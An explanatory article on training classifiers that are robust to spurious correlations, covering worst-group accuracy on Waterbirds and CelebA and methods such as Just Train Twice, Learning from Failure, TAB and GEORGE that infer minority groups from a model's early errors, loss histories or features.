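# Estimating spurious groups and reweighting samples without group labels: what the methods assume about training, and when the assumptions fail

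## What is a spurious group, and what does reweighting the data do?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. Training examples usually contain more than one feature that predicts the label. Photographs of cows tend to show grass, so a neural network can learn to label an image "cow" when it detects grass, and it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Grass is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, because it matches the label in most training examples but may not elsewhere. The animal's shape is the *core feature*, which determines the label and should still do so after deployment.

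Shortcuts also occur where mistakes have serious consequences. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. These markers happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

One family of corrections changes how much each training example counts, without changing the network's design. It gives more weight to examples that contradict the shortcut, so that relying on the shortcut reduces the training loss by less. This is fairly simple when a person has already marked those examples. Otherwise, an algorithm has to infer which examples these are, usually from how a model behaves early in training.

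### Waterbirds and its four groups

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds to create a shortcut of known strength. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. The remaining 5% of each have the opposite background.

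A *group* is one combination of class and spurious feature, and a *group label* is an annotation saying which combination an example has. The 4,795 training images in Waterbirds fall into four groups, with 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The shortcut agrees with the class label in the *majority groups* (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) but not in the *minority groups* (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). Some authors call examples in these groups "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", respectively. The *majority share*, ρ, is the fraction of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the class label. For Waterbirds it is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 0.95.

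Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for the input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. Every image has the same weight in the average. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. The 56 waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training set, so errors on them barely raise the average loss.

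Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group. In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type equally between the two backgrounds, which leaves enough images in the rare groups to measure accuracy. Their ERM network, trained until it fitted the training data, reached 97.3% average accuracy (weighted to the group proportions of the training set) and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

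That 60% depends a good deal on how the model is trained. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report 72.6% for ERM on the same dataset, and Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 73.2%. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got 85.5% by trying 50 combinations of training settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. A method's gain over ERM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how carefully the ERM baseline was tuned. The dataset also labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Differences of a point or two between methods on Waterbirds are probably not very reliable.

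### The arithmetic of reweighting

Suppose each minority example counts w times in the training loss and each majority example counts once. Out of n examples, the majority then carries a total weight of nρ and the minority a total weight of nw(1 − ρ). The majority's fraction of the whole, its effective share, is

ρ / (ρ + w(1 − ρ))

With w = 1, the effective share is ρ. At ρ = 0.95, a weight of 5 lowers it to 0.79, and a weight of 19 lowers it to exactly one half. A model that used only the background would then be right on half of the weighted data, no better than chance. Weights above 19 make the background predict the label again, but in reverse. At w = 50, for example, the effective share is 0.28.

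Setting the effective share to one half and solving for w gives w = ρ/(1 − ρ), which rises steeply as the shortcut gets stronger, from 99 at ρ = 0.99 to 199 at ρ = 0.995. *NeuronTune* (2025) shows that with a share of one half, the best-fitting linear model puts no weight on the spurious feature. Reweighting is less reliable for deep networks, for reasons explained below.

A weight of 19 removes the correlation between background and bird type in Waterbirds, but landbirds still have about 77% of the total weight because the dataset has far more of them. The more common choice is to weight each example by the inverse of its group's size, so that every group contributes equally to the training objective (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports test accuracy in all four groups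 before and after rebalancing with the true group labels, from a single run of each. The weights in the table are calculated from the group counts, with the weight for landbirds on land set to 1.

| Group | Training images | Weight per image | ERM accuracy | Accuracy after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 19.0 | 77.8% | 89.7% |
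| Waterbird on land | 56 | 62.5 | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.3 | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The minority groups gain 12 and 28 points, while the majority groups lose two or three. Accuracy for waterbirds on water falls slightly even though each of them now counts more than three times as much, which is what one would expect if the ERM network had been using the water to recognise them.

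The other dataset that recurs in this literature is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to predict whether a person is blond, and the shortcut is the person's sex. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 show men who are not blond, 22,880 show blond women, and only 1,387 show blond men.

A single ρ is misleading when the correlation differs between classes, as it does here. Women make up 94% of the blond images, but the images of people who are not blond divide almost evenly between the sexes, so the rule "women are blond, men are not" matches the label in only 55% of all images. Using ρ = 0.55 in the formula gives a weight of about 1.2, far too small to offset the scarcity of blond men. One has to calculate the weights within each class, which gives blond men a weight of about 16 relative to blond women and leaves the other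 class nearly unchanged. Waterbirds does not have this problem because its makers set ρ to 95% in both classes.

### What one can do with group labels

If every training example has a group label, the simplest remedy is *balanced sampling*, which draws each small training batch so that all groups appear equally often on average. This has the same effect on the expected loss as weighting examples by inverse group size. Another option is to discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images for Waterbirds.

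*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in g

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network, scaling each group's contribution by its weight. The weights therefore depend on the network's loss on each group, whereas in balanced sampling they depend only on the group's size.

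The difference between balanced sampling and group DRO matters on some data. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with balanced sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. The order was the same on CelebA (47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%). On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where words like "never" are a shortcut for "these sentences contradict each other", balanced sampling did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that forcing the groups to equal size does more harm than good on MultiNLI, because negation words appear in only a small part of the data and so the shortcut never dominates.

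The same team found little difference between the options on Waterbirds, where group DRO scored 87.1%, balanced sampling 87.6% and the 224-image subset 89.1%. Because so few images were enough for a network already trained on a large general image collection, the team asked whether the benchmark is too easy or whether reweighting makes poor use of the rest of the data.

All of these techniques change each group's effective share of the training objective, but a large network can satisfy that objective and still rely on the shortcut. It can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions. Once it fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so multiplying it by 19 makes little difference. When Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO to this point on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. A strong penalty on large network weights,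 which kept the network from fitting every example, raised it to 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues explain that when a straight boundary can separate the data, unregularised logistic regression ends up at the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest that boundary fix its position, so changing the examples' weights does not move it, as long as the weights stay positive. Discarding examples, as subsampling does, can move the boundary. In their experiments, only subsampling kept nearly all of its worst-group accuracy under weak regularisation.

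Reweighting also requires minority samples in the training set. At ρ = 1 there are none, so the effective share stays at 1 for any w. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a test of this on Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 82.2% worst-group accuracy when trained on the full training set and 27.6% when trained without the 240 minority images.

### Why the labels are often missing

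Waterbirds came with group labels because its makers chose each image's background. For datasets not built this way, someone has to go through the training set again to add the labels. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that the annotator must understand both the class and the spurious feature, which presumably makes these labels more expensive than ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of a toxic comment filter, which can use mentions of certain religions or races as shortcuts. To label the groups, a person would have to record every demographic identity that each comment mentions.

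Paying for annotation would not fully solve the problem, because people can only label shortcuts they have thought of. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a medical imaging classifier that seemed to detect disease differently in men and women. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using to predict disease and which appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. When the test data was balanced for drains and wires, the model performed equally well on both sexes, so labels for sex would have been the wrong ones to collect.

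Imperfect groups can still be useful. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the label for sex and gave group DRO a related one, whether the person was wearing lipstick, along with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO was given the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Estimating the groups is therefore reasonable to try, provided the estimates are related closely enough to the real shortcut.

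### Estimating groups and weighting samples

Methods that work without group labels differ in what they estimate. *Group estimation* assigns each training example to a *pseudo-group*, a stand-in for the missing label, and then uses these pseudo-groups for balanced sampling or group DRO. For example, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) clusters the network's outputs after the first few passes through the data and samples from each cluster in inverse proportion to its size. All examples in a pseudo-group get the same weight, and a person can look through each pseudo-group to see what its examples have in common.

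*Sample weighting* computes a weight for each example without first estimating groups. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks simultaneously and pushes the first towards whatever is easy to learn. An example's weight in training the second network is the first network's loss on it divided by the sum of both networks' losses on it, so the weight changes during training. Just Train Twice, which gives the same fixed extra weight to every example that a briefly trained model misclassifies, could count as either sample weighting or group estimation.

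The formula for the effective share also applies to sample weighting if w is the average weight of the minority examples divided by the average weight of the majority examples. To neutralise a shortcut with ρ = 0.95, w must be 19, however the weights vary from one image to the next.

Many methods of both kinds depend on the *early-learning assumption*, which is that a network learns the shortcut before it learns the core feature. Early in training, the network therefore classifies the majority examples correctly and gets the minority examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, wrong. This difference separates the majority groups from the minority groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, write the assumption as the condition that, after a model's first round of training, its prediction equals the value that the shortcut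 indicates in all but a small fraction ε of cases.

The assumption requires the network to learn the shortcut first and, at some point in training, to have learned little else. That point passes because a large network's loss eventually falls to near zero on both majority and minority examples. Kumar points out that someone therefore has to choose when to examine the network, and that researchers usually do so with the help of validation data that has group labels. Nam and colleagues saw the expected order in their experiments on coloured digits and corrupted photographs, but Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, constructed data on which a network learns the shortcut and the core feature at the same time.

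## How do methods use a model's early mistakes to find the minority group?

Under the early-learning assumption, a network's early mistakes fall mostly on the minority groups. Finding these mistakes requires only class labels, not group labels. Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and a 2024 method called TAB all turn a first network's mistakes, or its losses, into weights for training a better network. They differ mainly in when they observe the first network and how they keep it from also learning the core feature.

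### Training on whatever has the highest loss

An earlier approach has no separate step for finding the minority. It trains on whichever examples have the highest loss at the moment. Liu and colleagues tested a standard version, *CVaR DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk), which they also call joint DRO. It minimises

max over weights q of Σ qᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the qᵢ are non-negative, sum to one, and none exceeds 1/(αn)

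The maximum puts all the weight on the αn examples with the highest loss, so the objective is the average loss of the worst α fraction of the data. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, the 100 examples with the highest loss get a weight of 1/100 each and the other 900 get none. If every group has at least αn examples, this average is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so reducing it limits the loss of every group, whatever the groups are.

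The gains over ERM were small on three of four datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds, from 67.9% to 68.0% on MultiNLI, and from 57.4% to 60.5% on CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic identities are the shortcut. The gain was large only on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 64.4%.

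Liu and colleagues explain that the hardest examples include many unrelated to the groups of interest, and that the selection keeps changing. On Waterbirds, where the best α was 0.2, the selected fifth of the data at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the best α was 0.00852, which selects about as many images as there are blond men in the training set, but only 13% of the blond men were among them. The selection is probably unstable because training on an example lowers its loss, so the example drops out of the selection and the network can then get it wrong again.

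To test this explanation, the paper made Just Train Twice behave more like CVaR DRO by updating the choice of which Waterbirds images to upweight every K epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% for K = 10, 72.1% for K = 20, 86.8% for K = 30 and 88.6% for K = 50, compared with 86.7% when the choice stayed fixed. The paper concludes that keeping the choice fixed is critical, but the results support only the weaker claim that frequent updates reduced worst-group accuracy, since occasional updates did not.

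### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) makes the selection once, before the final model starts training:

1. Train an *identification model* with ERM for T epochs and stop.
2. Collect the *error set* E, the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the new set with ERM.

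The final model's loss is therefore

λ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the examples in E + Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the rest

At λ = 1 this is ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose the method's two added settings, T and λ, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so they still needed group labels for that set. The table shows the worst-group accuracies they reported in 2021. Only group DRO used group labels for the training set.

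| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, with results ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. (Liu and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives an average of 85%, presumably from a different version of the results.) The CivilComments result is weak evidence that JTT finds shortcuts, because balancing the toxic and non-toxic classes did about as well as group DRO there. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0% with JTT, compared with 92.9% for group DRO.

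Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the stopping time, T. In tests on Waterbirds with T between 20 and 100 epochs, it was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on both sides. A network stopped too early still makes mistakes of every kind, while one stopped too late has also fitted the minority images, so there are few mistakes to collect. The best T was 60 epochs on Waterbirds, 1 on CelebA and 2 on each of the text datasets. The gap between the two image datasets is smaller when measured in images shown to the network, at about 288,000 for Waterbirds and 163,000 for CelebA.

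The best values of λ in Liu and colleagues' search were 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on the text datasets, where they tried only 4, 5 and 6. The Waterbirds value is much higher than 19, the weight that would neutralise the shortcut if the error set contained exactly the minority images. The group frequencies they report imply that the error set has roughly 260 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water, which are a majority group. Counting each image in the error set 100 times puts water behind about 75% of the weighted waterbirds and 65% of the weighted landbirds, compared with 95% and 5% in the original data, so the background is only a weak predictor of the class.

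These extra majority images help. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Upweighting the true minority groups instead, using the group labels and a single weight for both, reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. Just Train Twice attributes these results to waterbirds and blond people being rare classes, at 23% and 15% of the training images, which a network tends to get wrong whatever the background. JTT's error set includes many of these images, so upweighting it partly corrects the class imbalance along with the shortcut. The particular images in the set seem to matter little, because swapping each for another from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

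JTT can therefore work without a clean error set, but it does need a moment in training when minority examples are much more likely than majority examples to be wrong. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that such a moment exists in a simplified model of a very wide network with two classes. Their condition is

βₛ(2ρ − 1) > β꜀

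where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. If it holds, there is a period from the start of training in which every majority example has an expected loss below log 2 and every minority example an expected loss above it. A loss of log 2 corresponds to a coin flip between two classes, so the examples above the line are the ones the network gets wrong, and in this idealised case the error set is exactly the minority.

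The condition depends on both how common and how strong the shortcut is. The spurious feature has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at ρ = 0.95, and at least twice as strong at ρ = 0.75. The theorem establishes that the period exists, but it does not give a value for T or show how long the period lasts on a real dataset. It also concerns losses averaged over random starting weights.

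A network can also fit the training data so well that it makes too few mistakes. *UNMASK* (2026) omits JTT from its comparison on CivilComments because the error rate of BERT, a pretrained language model, was only about 3%, too low for the upweighted training to converge. Liu and colleagues did get a result with BERT on this dataset. Their best runs used plain stochastic gradient descent for the identification model and AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, for the final model. Stochastic gradient descent may have fitted the data more slowly and so left more mistakes.

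### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), published a year before JTT, changes the first network's loss function, rather than stopping its training early, so that the network keeps relying on the shortcut.

Nam and colleagues started from an experiment with handwritten digits, each digit usually printed in its own colour. At ρ = 0.99, a network trained to recognise the digit was right on 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the shortcut. When they instead made colour the label and the digit's shape the potential shortcut, accuracy was 99.97%, and the correlation did almost no harm. They infer that a shortcut hurts only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in chest X-rays. A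 network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise an X-ray's source, but one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using the patient's condition.

The first of LfF's two networks, the biased network, minimises the *generalised cross-entropy* loss

(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p. For larger q, the gradient (the push that an example exerts on the network's weights) equals the usual gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the value that Nam and colleagues used, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual push and one at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The examples that the network already gets right therefore dominate its training, which makes it more confident about them and increases their influence further.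 If the shortcut is easier to learn, these are mostly majority examples.

The second network, which is the one to keep, minimises ordinary cross-entropy with each example weighted by its *relative difficulty*. This weight is the biased network's loss on the example divided by the sum of both networks' losses on it.

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label for a waterbird on land a probability of 0.10, and the second network gives it 0.50. Their losses are −ln 0.10 = 2.303 and −ln 0.50 = 0.693, so the image's weight is 2.303 / (2.303 + 0.693) = 0.769. For a waterbird on water, suppose the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.70. The losses are then 0.0202 and 0.357, and the weight is 0.054. The minority image therefore counts about 14 times as much as the majority image. If these two images were typical, the majority's effective share would drop from ρ = 0.95 to 0.57, fairly close to the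 0.5 that removes the correlation.

The contrast shrinks as the second network improves. If it gives both images a probability of 0.95 and the biased network doesn't change, the weights become 0.98 and 0.28, a ratio of only 3.5. The ratio stays high only if the biased network becomes still more confident about the majority without learning the minority, and the generalised loss pushes it in that direction.

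In an ablation, Nam and colleagues trained LfF's biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the generalised loss. LfF's score on the coloured digits at ρ = 0.99 fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ERM's 50.3%. The network trained with cross-entropy had learned enough about digit shapes to classify about half of the minority images correctly, so its losses no longer separated the groups well. JTT also uses ordinary cross-entropy, but stops training before the network classifies that many minority examples correctly.

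In the original experiments, the improvement over ERM was largest for strong shortcuts. On test sets with every combination of digit and colour equally common, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.4% at ρ = 0.95 and from 35.3% to 63.4% at ρ = 0.995. Group DRO, which had the group labels, reached 84.5% and 59.7%, but these are average accuracies and group DRO optimises for the worst group. On CelebA, accuracy in the minority groups rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. Nam and colleagues also built BAR (biased action recognition), a dataset of photographs showing six actions, each in a typical setting during training, such as climbing on rock walls, and in other settings in the test set. Average accuracy on BAR rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

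LfF needs no stopping time, but it is stricter about training in another way. The shortcut must be easier to learn than the core feature, and the biased network must not learn the core feature at any point in the run, because the second network uses the biased network's losses until the end. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that someone must judge whether a dataset's shortcut is of this kind, a yes-or-no judgement that takes less work than labelling groups.

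LfF is somewhat sensitive to how it is implemented and tuned. The original implementation replaces each loss in the weight formula with a running average over past steps to keep training stable, but *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) argues that such measures distort the weights. When Liu and colleagues tuned q for each dataset, the best value was 0.5 on both image datasets, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. At 0.00001 the generalised loss is practically ordinary cross-entropy, so the amplification was effectively switched off on CivilComments, where LfF gained just 1.4 points over ERM.

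Researchers have since tried other ways to amplify the shortcut. After every epoch, Fazla and Hashemi set each example's weight to exp(−loss / median loss). An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets less than 0.01.

### TAB: using the whole loss history

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, distrust any method that depends on examining the network at the right point in training. They tracked the fraction of minority examples that an ordinary network misclassified during training. It fell quickly, and at different speeds on Waterbirds and CelebA, so a stopping time that suits one dataset may be useless on another. Searching for a good stopping time normally requires group labels to judge the results. However, the average losses of majority and minority examples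 followed clearly different curves throughout training.

Their method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB), uses these curves:

1. Train an identification model until it fits the training set, recording every example's loss at each epoch. After T epochs each example has a list of T losses, its *loss history*.
2. Within each class, split the histories into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around two centres so that each point belongs to the nearer one. Treat the smaller cluster as the minority.
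3. Draw random copies from the smaller cluster and add them to the training set until it is as large as the other one.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged set.

Step 3 sets the weight automatically. If a class of 1,000 images splits into clusters of 900 and 100, each image in the smaller cluster counts nine times on average. Late epochs do little harm to the clustering, because once the network fits every training image, the losses are all near zero and barely affect the distances between loss histories. TAB can therefore train the identification model to the end, when JTT's error set would be almost empty.

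TAB doesn't need any single epoch to separate the groups well, but it still relies on the early-learning assumption. If a network learned the bird and the background at the same speed, the two groups would have similar loss histories and the clusters would reflect something else. Within each class, the losses of majority and minority examples must also develop more differently than those of any other two kinds of example, such as clear and blurred photographs. Finally, the minority must be the smaller cluster.

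Theoretical work by Fazla and Hashemi offers some support for using whole histories. They argue that when the network learns the spurious feature faster, that feature still affects any score that rises with the loss, including the sum of losses over training. They consider this a drawback because they want to measure how hard the bird itself is to recognise, but it helps separate the groups.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods without using group labels and chose every setting by average validation accuracy, except for Group DRO, which used group labels for training and for choosing settings. In the digit tasks, the model classifies coloured digits as odd or even (ρ = 0.99) or by value (ρ = 0.98). BAR has no group labels, so its figures are for the worst class.

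| Method | Odd or even | Digit value | Waterbirds | CelebA | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0% | 47.0% | 44.9% | 34.8% | 29.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 3.0% | 48.5% | 51.1% | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3% | 57.2% | 44.5% | 37.8% | 31.0% |
| TAB | 81.9% | 63.3% | 55.9% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| Group DRO | 57.7% | 59.3% | 68.5% | 85.7% | – |

TAB was the best of the methods without group labels on every task except CelebA, where it tied with LfF. Its lead over group DRO on the odd-or-even task probably means little. Group DRO's average accuracy there was only 59.0%, not far above chance for two classes, which suggests its training went badly. On CelebA, TAB improved on ERM by about five points but remained 46 points behind group DRO. The TAB paper describes this gain as moderate and suggests adding information about image content to the loss histories.

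The smaller clusters contained 66% of the minority examples on the odd-or-even task, 41% on Waterbirds and 29% on the digit-value task, so TAB misses many of them. The TAB paper also reports that minority examples make up 66% of the Waterbirds training set after step 3. This cannot be right as described, because the larger clusters are almost entirely majority images and make up half of that set by construction. The figure may refer to the smaller clusters alone.

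TAB reduces accuracy fairly little when a dataset has no known shortcut to remove. On one such dataset, of 200 bird species, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ERM and 69.9% for JTT. TAB requires a second training run on a set up to twice the original size, plus storage for one loss per example per epoch.

### What later runs found

JTT reached 44.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the 2024 comparison, about half of the 86.7% reported in 2021. Part of the drop comes from tuning without group labels, an effect that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure as a "price of unawareness". But their measure implies that even the best setting in their search would have reached only about 60%. They used a smaller network, and they gave JTT the learning rate and weight penalty that had suited ERM. Liu and colleagues had used a penalty 100 times stronger on this dataset, which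 keeps a large network from memorising the upweighted examples.

Several papers from 2026 quote JTT's 2021 scores for Waterbirds and CelebA instead of running the method again. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses them as reference numbers, even though its own Waterbirds model is a smaller network than the one that produced them. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), a software framework for comparing such methods on images, notes that existing code for the evaluation metrics is often specific to one dataset, which is one obstacle to new comparisons.

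Most of the new runs use other data, and in some of them JTT falls further behind group DRO than it did in 2021, when the largest gap was 7.8 points, on CelebA. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 60.4% worst-group accuracy for JTT on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. On two other datasets in the same paper, the gaps were 0.6 and 4.3 points. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), JTT reached 69.6% on coloured digits, compared with 88.3% for group DRO. It also scored 69.6% on the image dataset MetaShift, about 11 points below a group DRO score taken from earlier work. Both 2026 papers ran JTT as a baseline for a method of their own, so they may have tuned it less thoroughly than its inventors did. The original four datasets may also have happened to suit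 JTT.

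## How do methods estimate groups by clustering or partitioning the data?

Some methods split the whole training set into pseudo-groups instead of only selecting an error set to upweight. They differ in what they use to split the data (a network's features, outputs, explanations or mistakes) and in when they examine the network.

### Features of a trained network

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, start from a network that has finished ordinary training. Their method, GEORGE, has three steps:

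1. Train a network with ERM and record its features for every training example, meaning the activations of the last layer before the output.
2. Compress the features to fewer dimensions and cluster them separately within each class.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Standard clustering algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and minority groups are usually small. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary, then filters out those that look artificial. It chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

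Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect a network's features to separate the groups. The network's prediction depends only on its features, so if two groups in a class had the same feature distribution, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and a larger gap means that they differ more. The groups may still not form usable clusters, because distributions that differ can overlap heavily. The argument also gives no support when a network has memorised its training set, because there is then no accuracy gap on the data that GEORGE has to cluster.

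Their theorem needs stronger conditions. It assumes that each group's features follow their own Gaussian distribution and that the method has access to those features. One can then estimate a group's loss without deciding which examples belong to it. Each example x in the class gets the weight

w(x, c) = p(x | group c) / p(x | class containing c)

which is how much more common x is in group c than in the class as a whole. The weighted average loss over the class equals the group's own loss in expectation. Under these conditions, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as with true group labels. In the experiments, however, GEORGE assigns each example to a single cluster, which the theorem does not cover.

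GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. GEORGE did no better because its clusters mixed the groups too much. On Waterbirds, one cluster always contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds could make up as little as 19% of the cluster. Even if group DRO put all of the class's weight on such a cluster, 81% of the weighted waterbirds would still be on water. On CelebA, blond men could make up as little as 14% of their cluster.

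Sohoni and colleagues then clustered CelebA using features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection. The cluster for blond men now contained only about 68% of the blond men, but 93% of its members were blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. Missing a third of the blond men evidently did less harm than mixing them with blond women. On the other datasets, however, BiT features gave worse results than the ERM network's own features.

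Clusters can also reveal groups that nobody has labelled. In ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also split the benign images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The clusters helped diagnose the model, but training on them did not noticeably improve on ERM, and neither did training on the true groups.

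The pseudo-attribute method of Seo, Lee and Han (2022) also clusters a trained network's features. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) describes the method as weighting each cluster by the inverse of its size and by its running loss. This combines the ideas behind balanced sampling and group DRO. Like GEORGE, the method needs features that separate the groups, and the size weighting helps only if the minority falls in the smaller clusters.

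### Distance to the class centroids

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, replace clustering with a comparison of distances. They average the trained network's features over each class to get a centroid, C, and compute for every example

d(x) = ‖x − C_own‖² − ‖x − C_other‖²

where C_other is the nearest centroid of another class. Examples with positive d are closer to the wrong class, and the method treats them as the minority.

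The paper proves when this works in a simplified model with two equally common classes, y = ±1. Each example has a spurious feature Ba and a core feature y, plus noise unrelated to either. Here a = ±1 matches the label with probability ρ, and B is the strength of the shortcut relative to the core feature. The class centroids lie at ±((2ρ − 1)B, 1), ignoring the noise directions, which gives

d(x) = −4[1 + (2ρ − 1)B²ay]

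For majority examples ay = 1, so d is always negative. For minority examples ay = −1, and d is positive exactly when (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. This has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early mistakes, with B² in place of the ratio of the two feature strengths. The resemblance is expected, because a nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies examples that are closer to the wrong centroid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker shortcuts.

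The method takes the midpoint between the two pseudo-groups' average features as an estimate of where the centre of the class would be without the spurious correlation. It learns to rescale the features so that each example moves towards this centre, then retrains the final layer on equal numbers of examples from the two pseudo-groups. Both steps take seconds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.1%, but 74.0% when random examples replaced the pseudo-groups in the rescaling step. On the CheXpert chest X-rays, the method's worst-group accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO.

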